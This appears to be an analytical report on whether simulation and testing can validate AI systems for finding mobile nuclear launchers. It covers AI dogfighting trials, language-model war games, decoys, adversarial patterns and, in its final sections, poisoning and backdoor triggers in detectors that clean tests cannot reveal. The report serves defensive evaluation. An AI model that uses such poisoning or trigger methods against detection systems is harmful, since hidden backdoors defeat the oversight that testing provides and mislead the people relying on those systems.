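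American nuclear weapons scientists had many real explosions to check their simulations against. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012) counts 194 American tests between 1945 and 1958 and another 860 between 1961 and 1992. The early tests alone produced photographs of the fireball, seismic readings, chemical analysis of radioactive debris and records of how the reaction developed. According to the Department of Energy (2017), its scientists then broke the operation of a weapon into a sequence of steps, studied each with experiments and computer models, and combined them in large simulation codes. They could validate each part separately and use the records of whole explosions to check whether the parts fit together.

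Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* explains that the laboratories kept experimenting on plutonium in Nevada, using subcritical arrangements to avoid igniting a nuclear explosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing* also lists inspection of stockpiled weapons as a source of data.

Even the US programme for maintaining nuclear warheads without test explosions has to extrapolate. During the Cold War the United States typically replaced its weapons after 10 to 15 years, so, as Los Alamos notes, nobody studied how they aged. Warheads kept in service for decades are older than most of those tested. The scientists argue that ageing is a physical process, which they can measure in the laboratory and include in computer codes that already reproduce the old explosions. This is a good argument, but nobody has confirmed it with a full nuclear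 explosion.

The old nuclear test data may give the United States an advantage over its rivals. In 2025 President Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements left it unclear whether Trump meant explosions. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought a return to full tests would backfire, because other nations would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge.

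The United States can check its warhead codes against data from more than 1,000 nuclear explosions, but a planner simulating a disarming strike has no real one to compare it with. The adversary can also change its behavior in response to being modelled, whereas a warhead's design stays the same.

### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

Air combat is a closer comparison because it involves AI and an opponent. The AI's move from simulator to aircraft is also recent enough to show what changed.

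In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Air Combat Evolution, which opened with a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. DeMay, White and colleagues describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built an arena in which programs flew simulated F-16s against each other, one against one and much faster than real time. The laboratory supplied practice opponents of increasing skill. One of them, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, while the best had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. Eight teams competed, and in August 2020 the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

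By the zero-failure rule, five straight wins show only that the program would beat that pilot in that simulator more than about 55 per cent of the time. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, the contest used an unclassified, open-source model of the F-16 and gave the program perfect information about both aircraft, which is an advantage over a real pilot, who has to look for the enemy.

The military then replaced the simulated pieces with real ones, a few at a time.

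| Stage | Aircraft under AI control | Opponent | How the AI knew where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Other programs, then a pilot in a simulator | Exact data from the simulator |
| First flights, December 2022 | X-62A, a modified F-16 | Simulated | Exact data from the simulation |
| Dogfights, from September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot | Data supplied by the opponent |
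| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missile | Data from the simulation |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 training jet | Live infrared sensor |

The first flights, with a safety pilot aboard, went well. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme's manager, who reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes agents that had flown millions of simulated dogfights a day. The company expected them to win more than 90 per cent of the fights they began with an advantage and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of those they began on the defensive. But in the air, pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, which made the engagement hard to manage. They suggested a rule of thumb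 that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers built it into the training, and precision and safety improved immediately. Shield AI sells this technology and has reason to present it well, so its admission that simulator and aircraft "do not match one-to-one" is fairly strong evidence.

The U.S. Air Force reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to The Washington Times (2024), the team retrained its agents daily and reprogrammed the flights overnight. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory would say whether the AI or the human won the live dogfights, so outsiders cannot compare those outcomes with the 5–0 result.

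Even in those fights, the agent did not have to sense its opponent. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received everything it needed as data from the other aircraft. It worked from perhaps 100 numbers instead of a large volume of sensor readings, in which a radar can misjudge range and an infrared camera can lose a target that barely stands out against the sky. The flights also had no uncooperative adversary.

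In April 2026 the Air Force filled one of these gaps. AI agents steered the X-62A towards an airborne target using live infrared data (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). They made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes would support a claim of only about 90 per cent reliability. The target was a T-38, a US training jet (AVweb, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*), so the flights still did not test the agents against an enemy.

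Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by autumn 2026, AI-controlled aircraft were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range. That is a major success for training in simulation, but finding out where the simulator was wrong took years of flights. The team could also land the aircraft, reprogram it and send it up again within hours, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory.

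### The part with a mind of its own

Developers can measure an aircraft, a sensor or a warhead and improve the model until it matches the measurements. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) makes the usual case that agents keep more of their skills in a real aircraft when the simulator closely matches the equipment. Opponents are harder to model because physics doesn't determine their decisions. They may not have decided what to do yet, and they can change their minds if they learn what the attacker expects.

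Training an agent against copies of itself only partly prepares it for a human enemy. In the APL arena, each new agent fought earlier ones from a library, usually the more skilled ones, so that it would not become too used to a single style. An agent trained this way should cope with opponents that resemble those earlier agents, but a human enemy might do something that none of them tried.

In a simulated disarming strike, the result can depend more on one human decision than on all the engineering. Suppose, with invented figures, that the simulation gives a 98 per cent chance of destroying every launcher if the missiles are still on the ground when the warheads arrive. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the other side launches on warning, the attack succeeds 93 per cent of the time. If that chance is 50 per cent, the attack succeeds 49 per cent of the time. Perfecting the model of the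 missiles could add at most two points, but the result changes by 44 points depending on what planners guess a few frightened people will do.

Some planners might hope to remove that decision by using a cyberattack to disable the opponent's command network, which carries launch orders from leaders to crews. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real network, and Winter-Levy objected to relying on one because a replica is only as good as the attacker's knowledge. Suppose the attacker knows of four links that can carry a launch order and builds all four into the replica. The attack cuts each link 99 per cent of the time, independently, so it cuts all four about 96 per cent of the time. If the real network has a fifth link that the attacker doesn't know about, perhaps an old radio system kept for emergencies, the order gets through every time. The replica would still show a success rate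 of about 96 per cent, however many times the simulation was run.

The attacker can test some pieces. If the opponent uses commercial equipment, the attacker can buy the same model and check that the malware works on it. Spies may gain access to part of the real network, which would show that getting in is possible. But under the Pentagon's manual, validation should cover the connections as well as the parts, and the opponent hides the connections best. Watching the network in peacetime will not reveal a link that its owners switch on only in war. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani lists disabling command networks as one of three ways to undermine a second-strike capability, alongside destroying the arsenal and building missile defences. Simulations of disabling command networks probably deserve the least trust of the three, because the attacker has to guess at both the machinery and the people.

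### Language models at the war table

War games are an older way to study an opponent's decisions. People play the leaders on each side, and an umpire works out what follows from their moves. Language models can now play these roles, which makes it easy to repeat the same crisis hundreds of times.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models simulating their teams played a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the humans, but they differed significantly in particular actions and could be more aggressive. The most telling result was that describing the players to a model as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. This is a flaw we can recognize without knowing how a real crisis would end, because pacifists should not act like sociopaths.

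Those models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises that three newer models played against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though the comparison is not quite fair because the games began in severe crises and most of the years since 1945 did not. Even so, the comparison gives no support to treating the frequency of an outcome in such games as its probability in the world.

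The newer models explain their moves well, which makes them easier to believe. A general may find a simulated Chinese leader's reasoning convincing, but the general's idea of how such a leader thinks comes from histories, memoirs and news reports, and the model learned from much the same material. Their agreement shows that the model has absorbed the common view of such leaders, and that view might be wrong. Testers can't measure the model's accuracy because there is no record of real leaders deciding whether to launch after a disarming strike.

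Expert players are not ground truth either. An American professor playing a Chinese general can only approximate what the general would do, so a language model that matched the professor perfectly would have shown only that it can imitate the professor. Researchers who repeat the game 1,000 times learn very precisely how the language model plays, but they learn nothing more about how far its play differs from a real general's decisions.

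War games are still useful for finding possibilities that planners have overlooked. If a model playing the defender gives local commanders launch authority on the first day, and the planners had assumed that no one would do this, they can revise the attack plan to account for it. They need a response as long as the move is possible, even if it is unlikely.

### What simulation does well

A failure in simulation is worth investigating even if the program is inaccurate, and engineers can often check the cause on real equipment. If a disarming strike failed in simulation under generous assumptions, for example, that would be a strong argument against trying it. Success is weaker evidence because it may depend on something the developers left out of the simulation.

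Simulations are better at ranking designs than at predicting how well each will do. If one search plan finds 95 per cent of simulated launchers and another finds 90 per cent, and the simulation overstates both rates by seven points, the real rates are 88 and 83 per cent, so the first plan is still better. But the ranking can be wrong if the error affects one plan more than the other. If only the first plan relies on pictures arriving promptly, delays in real use might reduce its rate to 80 per cent while the second plan's stays at 90.

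Some conditions are too dangerous to test except in simulation. According to Shield AI, the X-62A had to stay at least 10,000 feet up and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft during its flights. A simulated aircraft can hit the ground repeatedly while its developers work out why. The Pentagon's manual allows simulation when live testing is too dangerous, when a mission is too large to stage, or when it requires enemy equipment the testers don't have.

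Planners can perhaps learn the most from a simulation by changing one assumption at a time and seeing how much the result changes. Bunn and Tsipis worked in much this way in 1983 when they calculated the effects of a Soviet attack on American silos. An analyst could do the same for a launcher search, then use the few available live trials to test whichever assumption changes the result most. A leader who sees only the average of all those runs cannot tell how much each assumption matters.

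### Whether more capable AI narrows the gap

AI is already making simulation better. It can write and check the code and explore far more cases than a human team. It can also learn to cope with a simulator's mistakes, as a US Air Force project called Have Remy showed in 2025. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to dodge missiles using "billions of simulated missions". The early simulations were simple, and the engineers varied them at random so that agents could not rely on the quirks of any one version. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and Aerospace America reports that at least five of them then controlled the X-62A over about half a dozen flights.

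The agents mostly did what the team expected. Once, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The participants who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the method had transferred the agents' skills from simulation to real flight. They were judging their own project, and the missiles were simulated, but the agents could fly a real aircraft. DARPA (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, so the success is no longer limited to one special aircraft.

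Randomly varying the conditions in a simulation works when real conditions fall within the range the developers tried. They can vary the wind, the aircraft's weight and the delay in its controls because they know these things exist and roughly how large they can be. To vary how well launch crews hide, they first have to list the hiding places. A more capable AI could draw up a much longer list, and would surely think of places people had missed, but it could not determine which hiding place the crews will use or whether the list is complete.

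AI might help more by making better use of the few occasions when the opponent's real behaviour is visible. Missile units practise leaving their garrisons, and satellites photograph some of these exercises. Analysts could have a simulation predict where the launchers will go in the next exercise, compare the prediction with the pictures, and refine the simulation. This would apply the loop that the Pentagon prescribes to the actual opponent. If the predictions kept coming true, planners would have real evidence that the simulation can predict exercises. But the comparison would cover only the launchers that the satellites found, and the crews in these drills know that foreigners are watching.

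## Testing against concealment and decoys

Crews that know satellites are overhead can also save their best disguises for a war. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that an adversary may never practise with its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, which makes it hard to be confident that software for finding launchers would work in wartime. An army can learn its enemy's methods of deception over months of conventional fighting, but it probably wouldn't have that chance before a nuclear strike.

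Even an accidental disguise can defeat a system that has passed its tests. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile defence system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to the software before the system worked against the missiles.

A test score averages results over the disguises the testers included, but an opponent can choose the most effective one. In an invented example, a detector finds 784 of 800 launchers in the open, 120 of 150 under ordinary netting, and 15 of 50 under netting that also blocks heat. Its overall score is 92 per cent, but if the opponent puts heat-blocking netting over every launcher, the expected rate is 30 per cent. Snow can also lower a score, but an opponent can deliberately exploit the detector's weaknesses, so the lowest test result is a better guide than the average for targets that hide.

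### Hiding, moving and imitating

Hiding the launcher keeps its signal from reaching the sensor. A tunnel blocks nearly every signal, while a net may block a camera but not a radar. Software may still detect a launcher in a tunnel from fresh tracks leading to the door.

An accurate satellite picture goes out of date when the truck moves. A fair test therefore scores the reported position against the truck's position when a weapon would have arrived, which may be half an hour after the satellite passed.

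Decoys cause false alarms instead of misses, so testers who count only the launchers found will not notice their effect. An opponent can also disguise a real launcher as an ordinary vehicle. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. They think even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. If 100 such launchers were mixed with 10,000 identical lorries, even a perfect image-recognition program could only assign each vehicle a probability of about 1 per cent of being a launcher.

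A misleading pattern fools only the software. A person looking at the photograph still sees a launcher, but the program labels it as something else or fails to detect it.

### How decoys swamp a good detector

Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 10,000 ordinary trucks. A detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the trucks. The opponent then sends out 500 decoys, each with an 80 per cent chance of fooling it. (All these figures are invented.)

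| | Number present | Share marked as launchers | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Ordinary trucks | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Decoys | 500 | 80% | 400 |

Without decoys, the detector gives 195 alerts, of which 95, or 49 per cent, are real. With decoys, it gives 595, and only 16 per cent are real. The detection rate is still 95 per cent, so a report that gave only that figure would show no change. An attacker who hit every alert would need 595 weapons to destroy 95 of the 100 launchers.

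If the developers made the detector stricter, it might mark only 20 per cent of the decoys and one truck in 1,000, but find only 70 per cent of the launchers. About 39 per cent of its 180 alerts would then be real. That would be much better for an analyst with a long queue, but disastrous for a disarming strike, because 30 launchers would be missing from the list.

Ordinary traffic can have the same effect as decoys. Fetter and Sankaran note that a false-alarm rate of only 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That would require about a million other vehicles for each launcher, or fewer if the satellites photograph them many times, since each picture is another chance for a mistake.

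### Losing track of a launcher

An attacker could avoid searching the whole country again by following each launcher from the moment it leaves its garrison. *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, modelled how well radar satellites could do this. Radar matters because ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions occur together in about 30 per cent of all hours over land. They checked a year of weather at four American nuclear bases and found that a camera could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

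MacDonald designed several sets of satellites, simulated how often each would detect launchers, and modelled how the searcher's uncertainty about the launchers' positions changed. He then worked out how an attacker could cover the possible positions with warheads, using model attacks on a major power and on a weaker one. An unsigned grant proposal on the same subject, which the Stanton Foundation published as *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), explains that this kind of model treats the attacker's knowledge of a launcher's position as a spread of probabilities over the map. The spread narrows with each detection or clear view of an empty road, and widens again whenever no sensor is watching.

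A mobile launcher's crew can predict when satellites will pass, so it can drive in the gaps and hide during the passes. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour during a 30-minute gap, and one warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres. If the launcher can drive in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle 20 kilometres in radius, and the attacker needs at least 16 warheads to cover it. After a second gap with no sighting, the attacker needs at least 64. If the launcher must stay on a single road, four warheads are enough after the first gap and eight after the second. These speeds and distances are invented, but they illustrate how much the number of warheads needed depends on the road network.

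According to MacDonald, tracking mobile missiles would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap or already available countermeasures could work against the system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to meaningfully threaten the missiles' survival. The Stanton proposal names jammers and simple physical decoys as countermeasures, though it calls its findings tentative. In a later seminar, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that other scholars had implicitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in how crews operate were enough to protect the launchers today.

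MacDonald's cost estimate is the part of his analysis most likely to be out of date. Fetter and Sankaran report that a Finnish company builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, although each can search only about a hundredth as much ground as the large ones in a 2007 congressional study. If MacDonald's 50 satellites were large ones, roughly 5,000 small ones could match their search rate for $25 billion to $50 billion, plus launch and operation. This estimate is crude because small radars may be poor at detecting slow vehicles. But even if satellites became cheap enough to close every gap in coverage, jammers and decoys would still work, and they could become cheaper too.

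### The case that hunters did better than critics thought

Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that scholars have repeatedly underestimated American intelligence. In the 1950s, most analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, assumed that the United States could not find Soviet air bases. The United States had in fact debriefed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, many of them former prisoners of war, and was using their reports to pick targets. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew this, complained that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences.

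The United States also tracked Soviet submarines, another supposedly hopeless target. It laid listening devices on the seabed that could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away, then sent its own submarines to follow the ones it detected, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the ones they were following at least three times. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that his forces could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew which were in port and which were at sea.

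This is unusually good evidence, because the Navy was practising on the opponent's real submarines and could tell when it lost one. But it applied only to how those submarines behaved at the time. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in defended waters close to home, where the seabed listening system worked much less well. The Navy had to develop new ways to follow them, and Long and Green think it kept much of its ability to do so.

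The record on mobile missiles is thinner. After the Soviet Union deployed a road-mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. Long and Green note that an SS-25 launcher weighed over 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads, and travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, who might talk to one another by radio. Over months, eavesdroppers could learn which code name meant which parking place. There are signs that this worked, but censors removed two full pages on the subject from a declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, so outsiders cannot tell whether those pages report success.

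They also reject the 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers as a guide to future hunts. The United States had not studied the Scud force beforehand, the crews communicated by landline and courier, and the launchers weighed less than half as much as an SS-25. Commanders also took fewer risks than they would have against nuclear weapons, and did not intend to cover an uncertain position with nuclear warheads. These differences are good reasons not to assume that the next hunt will fail in the same way, but they don't show that it will succeed.

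According to the same NSA history, the United States' official standard for the SS-25 programme was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. A system that destroyed 75 of 100 launchers would leave 25. This might be enough for damage limitation, but not for a disarming strike. Long and Green take no position on whether an American counterforce strike would have worked at any date, so their history contradicts MacDonald less than it first seems to. They show that a state can find many mobile targets through patient surveillance, while MacDonald shows how a careful crew can stop radar satellites from tracking it.

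### What a second sensor adds

Long and Green are most confident in combining sensors. An intercepted radio call gives a rough area, a stealthy drone watches it, and sensors disguised as rocks count the vehicles going past. Since 1991 the United States has built a system that combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a transmitter quickly. The drone they cite, the RQ-170, flew over Iran and Pakistan undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011, and they accept that dense Russian or Chinese air defences would be harder to enter.

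Suppose a second sensor, whose errors are independent of the first's, joins the detector in the invented example. It also finds 95 per cent of launchers and marks 1 per cent of trucks, but the decoys look right only to a camera, so they fool the second sensor just 10 per cent of the time. If planners count a target only when both sensors agree, they get about 131 alerts, of which 69 per cent are real, up from 16 per cent with the detector alone. However, they miss about ten launchers instead of five. If planners count a target when either sensor reports it, they miss one launcher in 400 but get about 709 alerts, of which 14 per cent are real.

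A second sensor can reduce false alarms or misses, and planners have to choose how many of one to accept in order to reduce the other. More sensors improve this tradeoff as long as they fail for different reasons, but a tunnel hides a launcher from cameras, radar and drones alike. A decoy that also has the right radar reflection, heat and radio traffic is much harder to build than a painted shape, though Fetter and Sankaran think the radio traffic is easy to imitate. Generative AI could produce decoy transmissions that are difficult to tell from real ones, and an opponent could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one.

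### Patterns that fool software

Researchers have known since about 2013 that small, calculated changes to a picture can make image-recognition software give the wrong answer, even if a person notices nothing. The attacker works out which pixel changes would push the program most strongly towards a mistake. The same changes often fool other programs too, so the attacker can build a substitute program and use it to work out the changes.

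*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US Department of Defense, measured how much an attacker needs to know about an AI system to fool it. The researchers trained a simple program to sort small pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73 per cent accuracy, and then attacked it with different amounts of inside knowledge.

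| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything about the program | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing at random would score about 10 per cent. Keeping the program secret therefore helped a little, but an attacker who knew almost nothing about it still ruined its accuracy. When the researchers blurred that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy recovered only to 20 per cent.

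All of these were digital attacks, in which the researchers altered the picture itself. An opponent usually cannot alter a satellite's images and would have to paint or print a pattern on the truck. The pattern must then keep working despite mud and changes in angle, distance and light. This is sometimes possible. In one well-known experiment, the pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made software classify it as a rifle. Zhang and colleagues also flew a drone over printed patterns to study the practical difficulties, and concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge, and cheaper methods often work better.

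That is reassuring about patterns but not about finding launchers, because the cheaper methods include ordinary camouflage. The study also covered only attempts to hide and left decoys for later work. In its scenario, analysts review what the software marks, so they have a chance to reject a decoy, but nobody reviews a launcher the software misses.

Fetter and Sankaran are more worried about the patterns themselves. They cite a 2020 paper in which researchers broke 13 recently proposed defences, but note that nobody has found an attack that works against everything. This kind of weakness may be tolerable in a system used every day. Zhang and colleagues point out that once operators discover a particular attack, developers can often correct the software easily and send out an update within hours. But how long discovery takes depends partly on luck, and in a disarming strike the discovery would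 come too late.

### Tyres, wooden launchers and other cheap tricks

In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. A NATO official told CNN that the alliance believed the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft against drones, but did not know whether they would work. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make an aircraft difficult for many computer-vision programs to recognise. The tyres could serve both purposes, but neither official published measurements.

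In Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian drones reached bombers that had tyres on them, but human operators may have been steering the drones, so the attack does not show whether tyres can confuse software. Testers could answer that question quite easily by photographing a parked aircraft from the same positions with and without tyres, running both sets of images through several detectors, and comparing how often they detect the aircraft in each set.

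There is better evidence that decoys can fool people and machines working together. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of its American-supplied rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions, and according to Ukrainian officials they drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to destroy more of these launchers than the United States had supplied. The officials had reason to exaggerate, but the mechanism is plausible, and it shows how a decoy can add false kills to a strike record as well as waste a missile.

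### Geist's argument that AI helps the hider

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that AI might help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is searching. Until recently, most discussion had assumed that better computers would favour the searcher. A hider has complete data on its own forces and can use AI to plan which decoys, false signals and real movements would be most confusing. They called such a planner a "fog of war machine". The searcher has to build its software from incomplete data, some of which the hider has planted. A fake may work without being convincing if it makes the real picture impossible to interpret.

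In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist doubts that more sensors and computing power will end the uncertainty. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review by Lin (2025), sets out Geist's two main reasons: information may be false, and a searcher needs some theory of which reports to ignore. More reports cannot supply that theory, because they may be false too.

The other reason is computational. If 20 similar trucks enter a wood and 20 come out, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match those going in with those coming out. Good methods avoid checking them all when there are only two sets of sightings to match. With three or more sets, no known method is guaranteed to be quick in every large case. A new sensor may rule out some of the possibilities, but it also adds reports that the computer must reconcile with the others.

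Lin points out that this result concerns the worst cases. Many real searches may be much easier, since a 100-ton launcher, for example, cannot leave the wood by a footpath. It is also unclear whether an opponent could deliberately produce the hardest cases just by sending out more trucks. An approximate answer can be good enough if the designers understand the problem well, but correctly following 95 trucks in 100 would still not be enough for a disarming strike.

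Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, has advanced very fast, contrary to some earlier technical pessimism. Geist and Blumenthal expected it to be hard to go far beyond the method's known limits, and Fetter and Sankaran cited a study that called continued progress unsustainable. AI systems in 2026 can work through large collections of pictures, intercepts and documents, write their own analysis software, and help to design better search methods. Better algorithms can shorten calculations, so this progress weakens the computational argument. It does less to weaken the argument about false information, because a better algorithm still cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor.

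AI could still help the searcher a great deal by finding clues the hider overlooked. A launcher disguised as a grocery lorry may keep odd hours, avoid weak bridges or be followed by armed guards. The hider can remove the guards, but the nuclear missile would then travel unprotected. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make systems for finding mobile launchers practical. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible for a time. If only one side had such a system, the hider's advantages might well not be enough.

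The hider is getting better tools too. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes the use of generative AI to create false radar, heat and sound signatures, which other machines take in as data. But the hider also has a testing problem. Lin says that it can try countermeasures on its own forces with its own attack simulator, but that simulator is only as good as its knowledge of the searcher's secret sensors and software. The hider needs less confidence than the searcher, though. A hider with 100 launchers can succeed even if most of its disguises fail, because the searcher can tolerate missing only a few.

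Nobody has the data to say whether hiding or finding has gained more. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND group that includes Geist, describe their assessment of the question as preliminary. Iran's mobile launchers survived a campaign that used a great deal of AI, but partly for reasons unrelated to detection. Even if Geist's argument is not right in general, a test of a particular system against disguises that people designed without AI may be too easy, because the opponent may have AI as well.

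### What a tester can do

Testers should vary the disguises at least as carefully as they vary the weather, and report a separate result for each. They should also keep some disguises out of the training data. Fetter and Sankaran cite research in which networks trained on one kind of image distortion recognised pictures with that distortion better than people did, but did very badly with other kinds. A launcher detector may behave in the same way. With five kinds of netting, testers could train the detector five times, leaving out a different kind each time. If it finds 95 per cent of launchers under familiar nets and 60 per cent under unfamiliar ones (invented figures), 60 per cent is the better forecast for a war. Even that may be optimistic, because five nets from the same army are probably more like one another than like the opponent's.

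A tester can also measure what it costs to fool the system. Suppose a decoy costs $20,000 and works 80 per cent of the time. Each false alert then costs the opponent $25,000 on average, and the 400 in the example cost $10 million in all. If an update cuts the decoy's success rate to 20 per cent, a false alert costs $100,000, and the developers can fairly claim progress. But the decoy makers should then get another turn. If they can restore the 80 per cent rate by adding a $20,000 heater, the cost falls to $50,000. The useful figure is the cost per false alert after both sides have stopped finding improvements or have run out of time. The time needed to set up a disguise is also worth recording, because one that takes a crew six hours to put up is little use to a launcher that has to move every two hours.

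The same trials should test a pattern both digitally and physically. If a pattern hides a truck in 90 of 100 edited photographs but only 30 of 100 real flights, the flights are the better guide. Testers should still not treat 30 per cent as the upper limit, since the opponent may have a better printer and more time to practise.

Finally, the testers should list the countermeasures they never tried, such as jamming the radar satellites, hiding in road tunnels, or putting launchers in ordinary lorries. Suppose the system coped with all 12 disguises in its trials. Even if those were a random sample of what the opponent might use, the zero-failure rule would support claiming only about a 78 per cent chance of coping with the next one. The sample is not random, because the testers chose disguises they could think of and afford, and the opponent will look for one they left out. If intelligence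 reports show that the opponent has just bought 200 heat-blocking covers, and these are on the untried list, the system's results against other disguises give no reason to expect it to find launchers hidden under them.

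## Checking for poisoned training data

An opponent can try to fool a launcher detector before it is finished by poisoning its training data, which means altering what the model learns from so that it later makes errors that help the attacker. A disguise usually hides one launcher at a time, but a poisoned detector could miss every launcher that crews have painted with a certain mark. This is about the worst kind of shared fault for a disarming strike, because the opponent decides when it appears.

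### What poisoning does to a model

The crudest poisoning makes a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage to language models by how much worse they predict clean text after training on partly corrupted text. The damage follows an approximate power law, so each doubling of the corrupted share multiplies it by about the same factor. According to the National Academies, testers can catch this kind of attack with held-back data, because the model's score on that data falls below the required level.

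That works only if the test data are clean. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) altered the backgrounds of radar pictures of eight types of military vehicle so that each background revealed the type. A program trained on these pictures got 99.86 per cent right on test pictures with the same alteration, but only 82.18 per cent on the unaltered ones. Testers who got the training and test pictures from the same supplier would have seen only the higher score.

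An attacker can also target one type of object. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of launchers, of which 20 show a new model. A clean detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers, old and new. A poisoned one finds 95 per cent of the old models and none of the new, so its overall score is 93.1 per cent, a drop that testers might put down to chance. Scoring each model separately would expose the fault, provided the testers had reliable pictures of the new one. Inspecting the training pictures may not reveal the poisoning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment, Poison Frogs, that poisoned an image classifier without any single training example looking suspicious.

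A backdoor is a learned fault that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The idea dates from BadNets, a 2017 study in which image classifiers did well on test data but misread a stop sign when it carried a simple visual mark. A later example from Reese and colleagues is closer to finding launchers. Their detector finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a small patch on it.

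### Why a clean test cannot find a backdoor

If a backdoored detector gives the same answers as a clean one on every picture without the trigger, both will get the same score on any test set that lacks the trigger, however large it is. The backdoored detector could pass all 5,840 tests that a disarming strike on 100 launchers would require and still miss all 100 in use, because the trigger would change its chance of a miss.

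There are too many possible triggers for testers to try them all. A patch of five by five squares, each black or white, has about 34 million possible patterns. A program that tests one pattern every tenth of a second would need about 39 days to try them all on one photograph, and about 218 years for a patch of six by six squares. The trigger might also be a colour tint over the whole picture, or a patch that works only in one position. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable.

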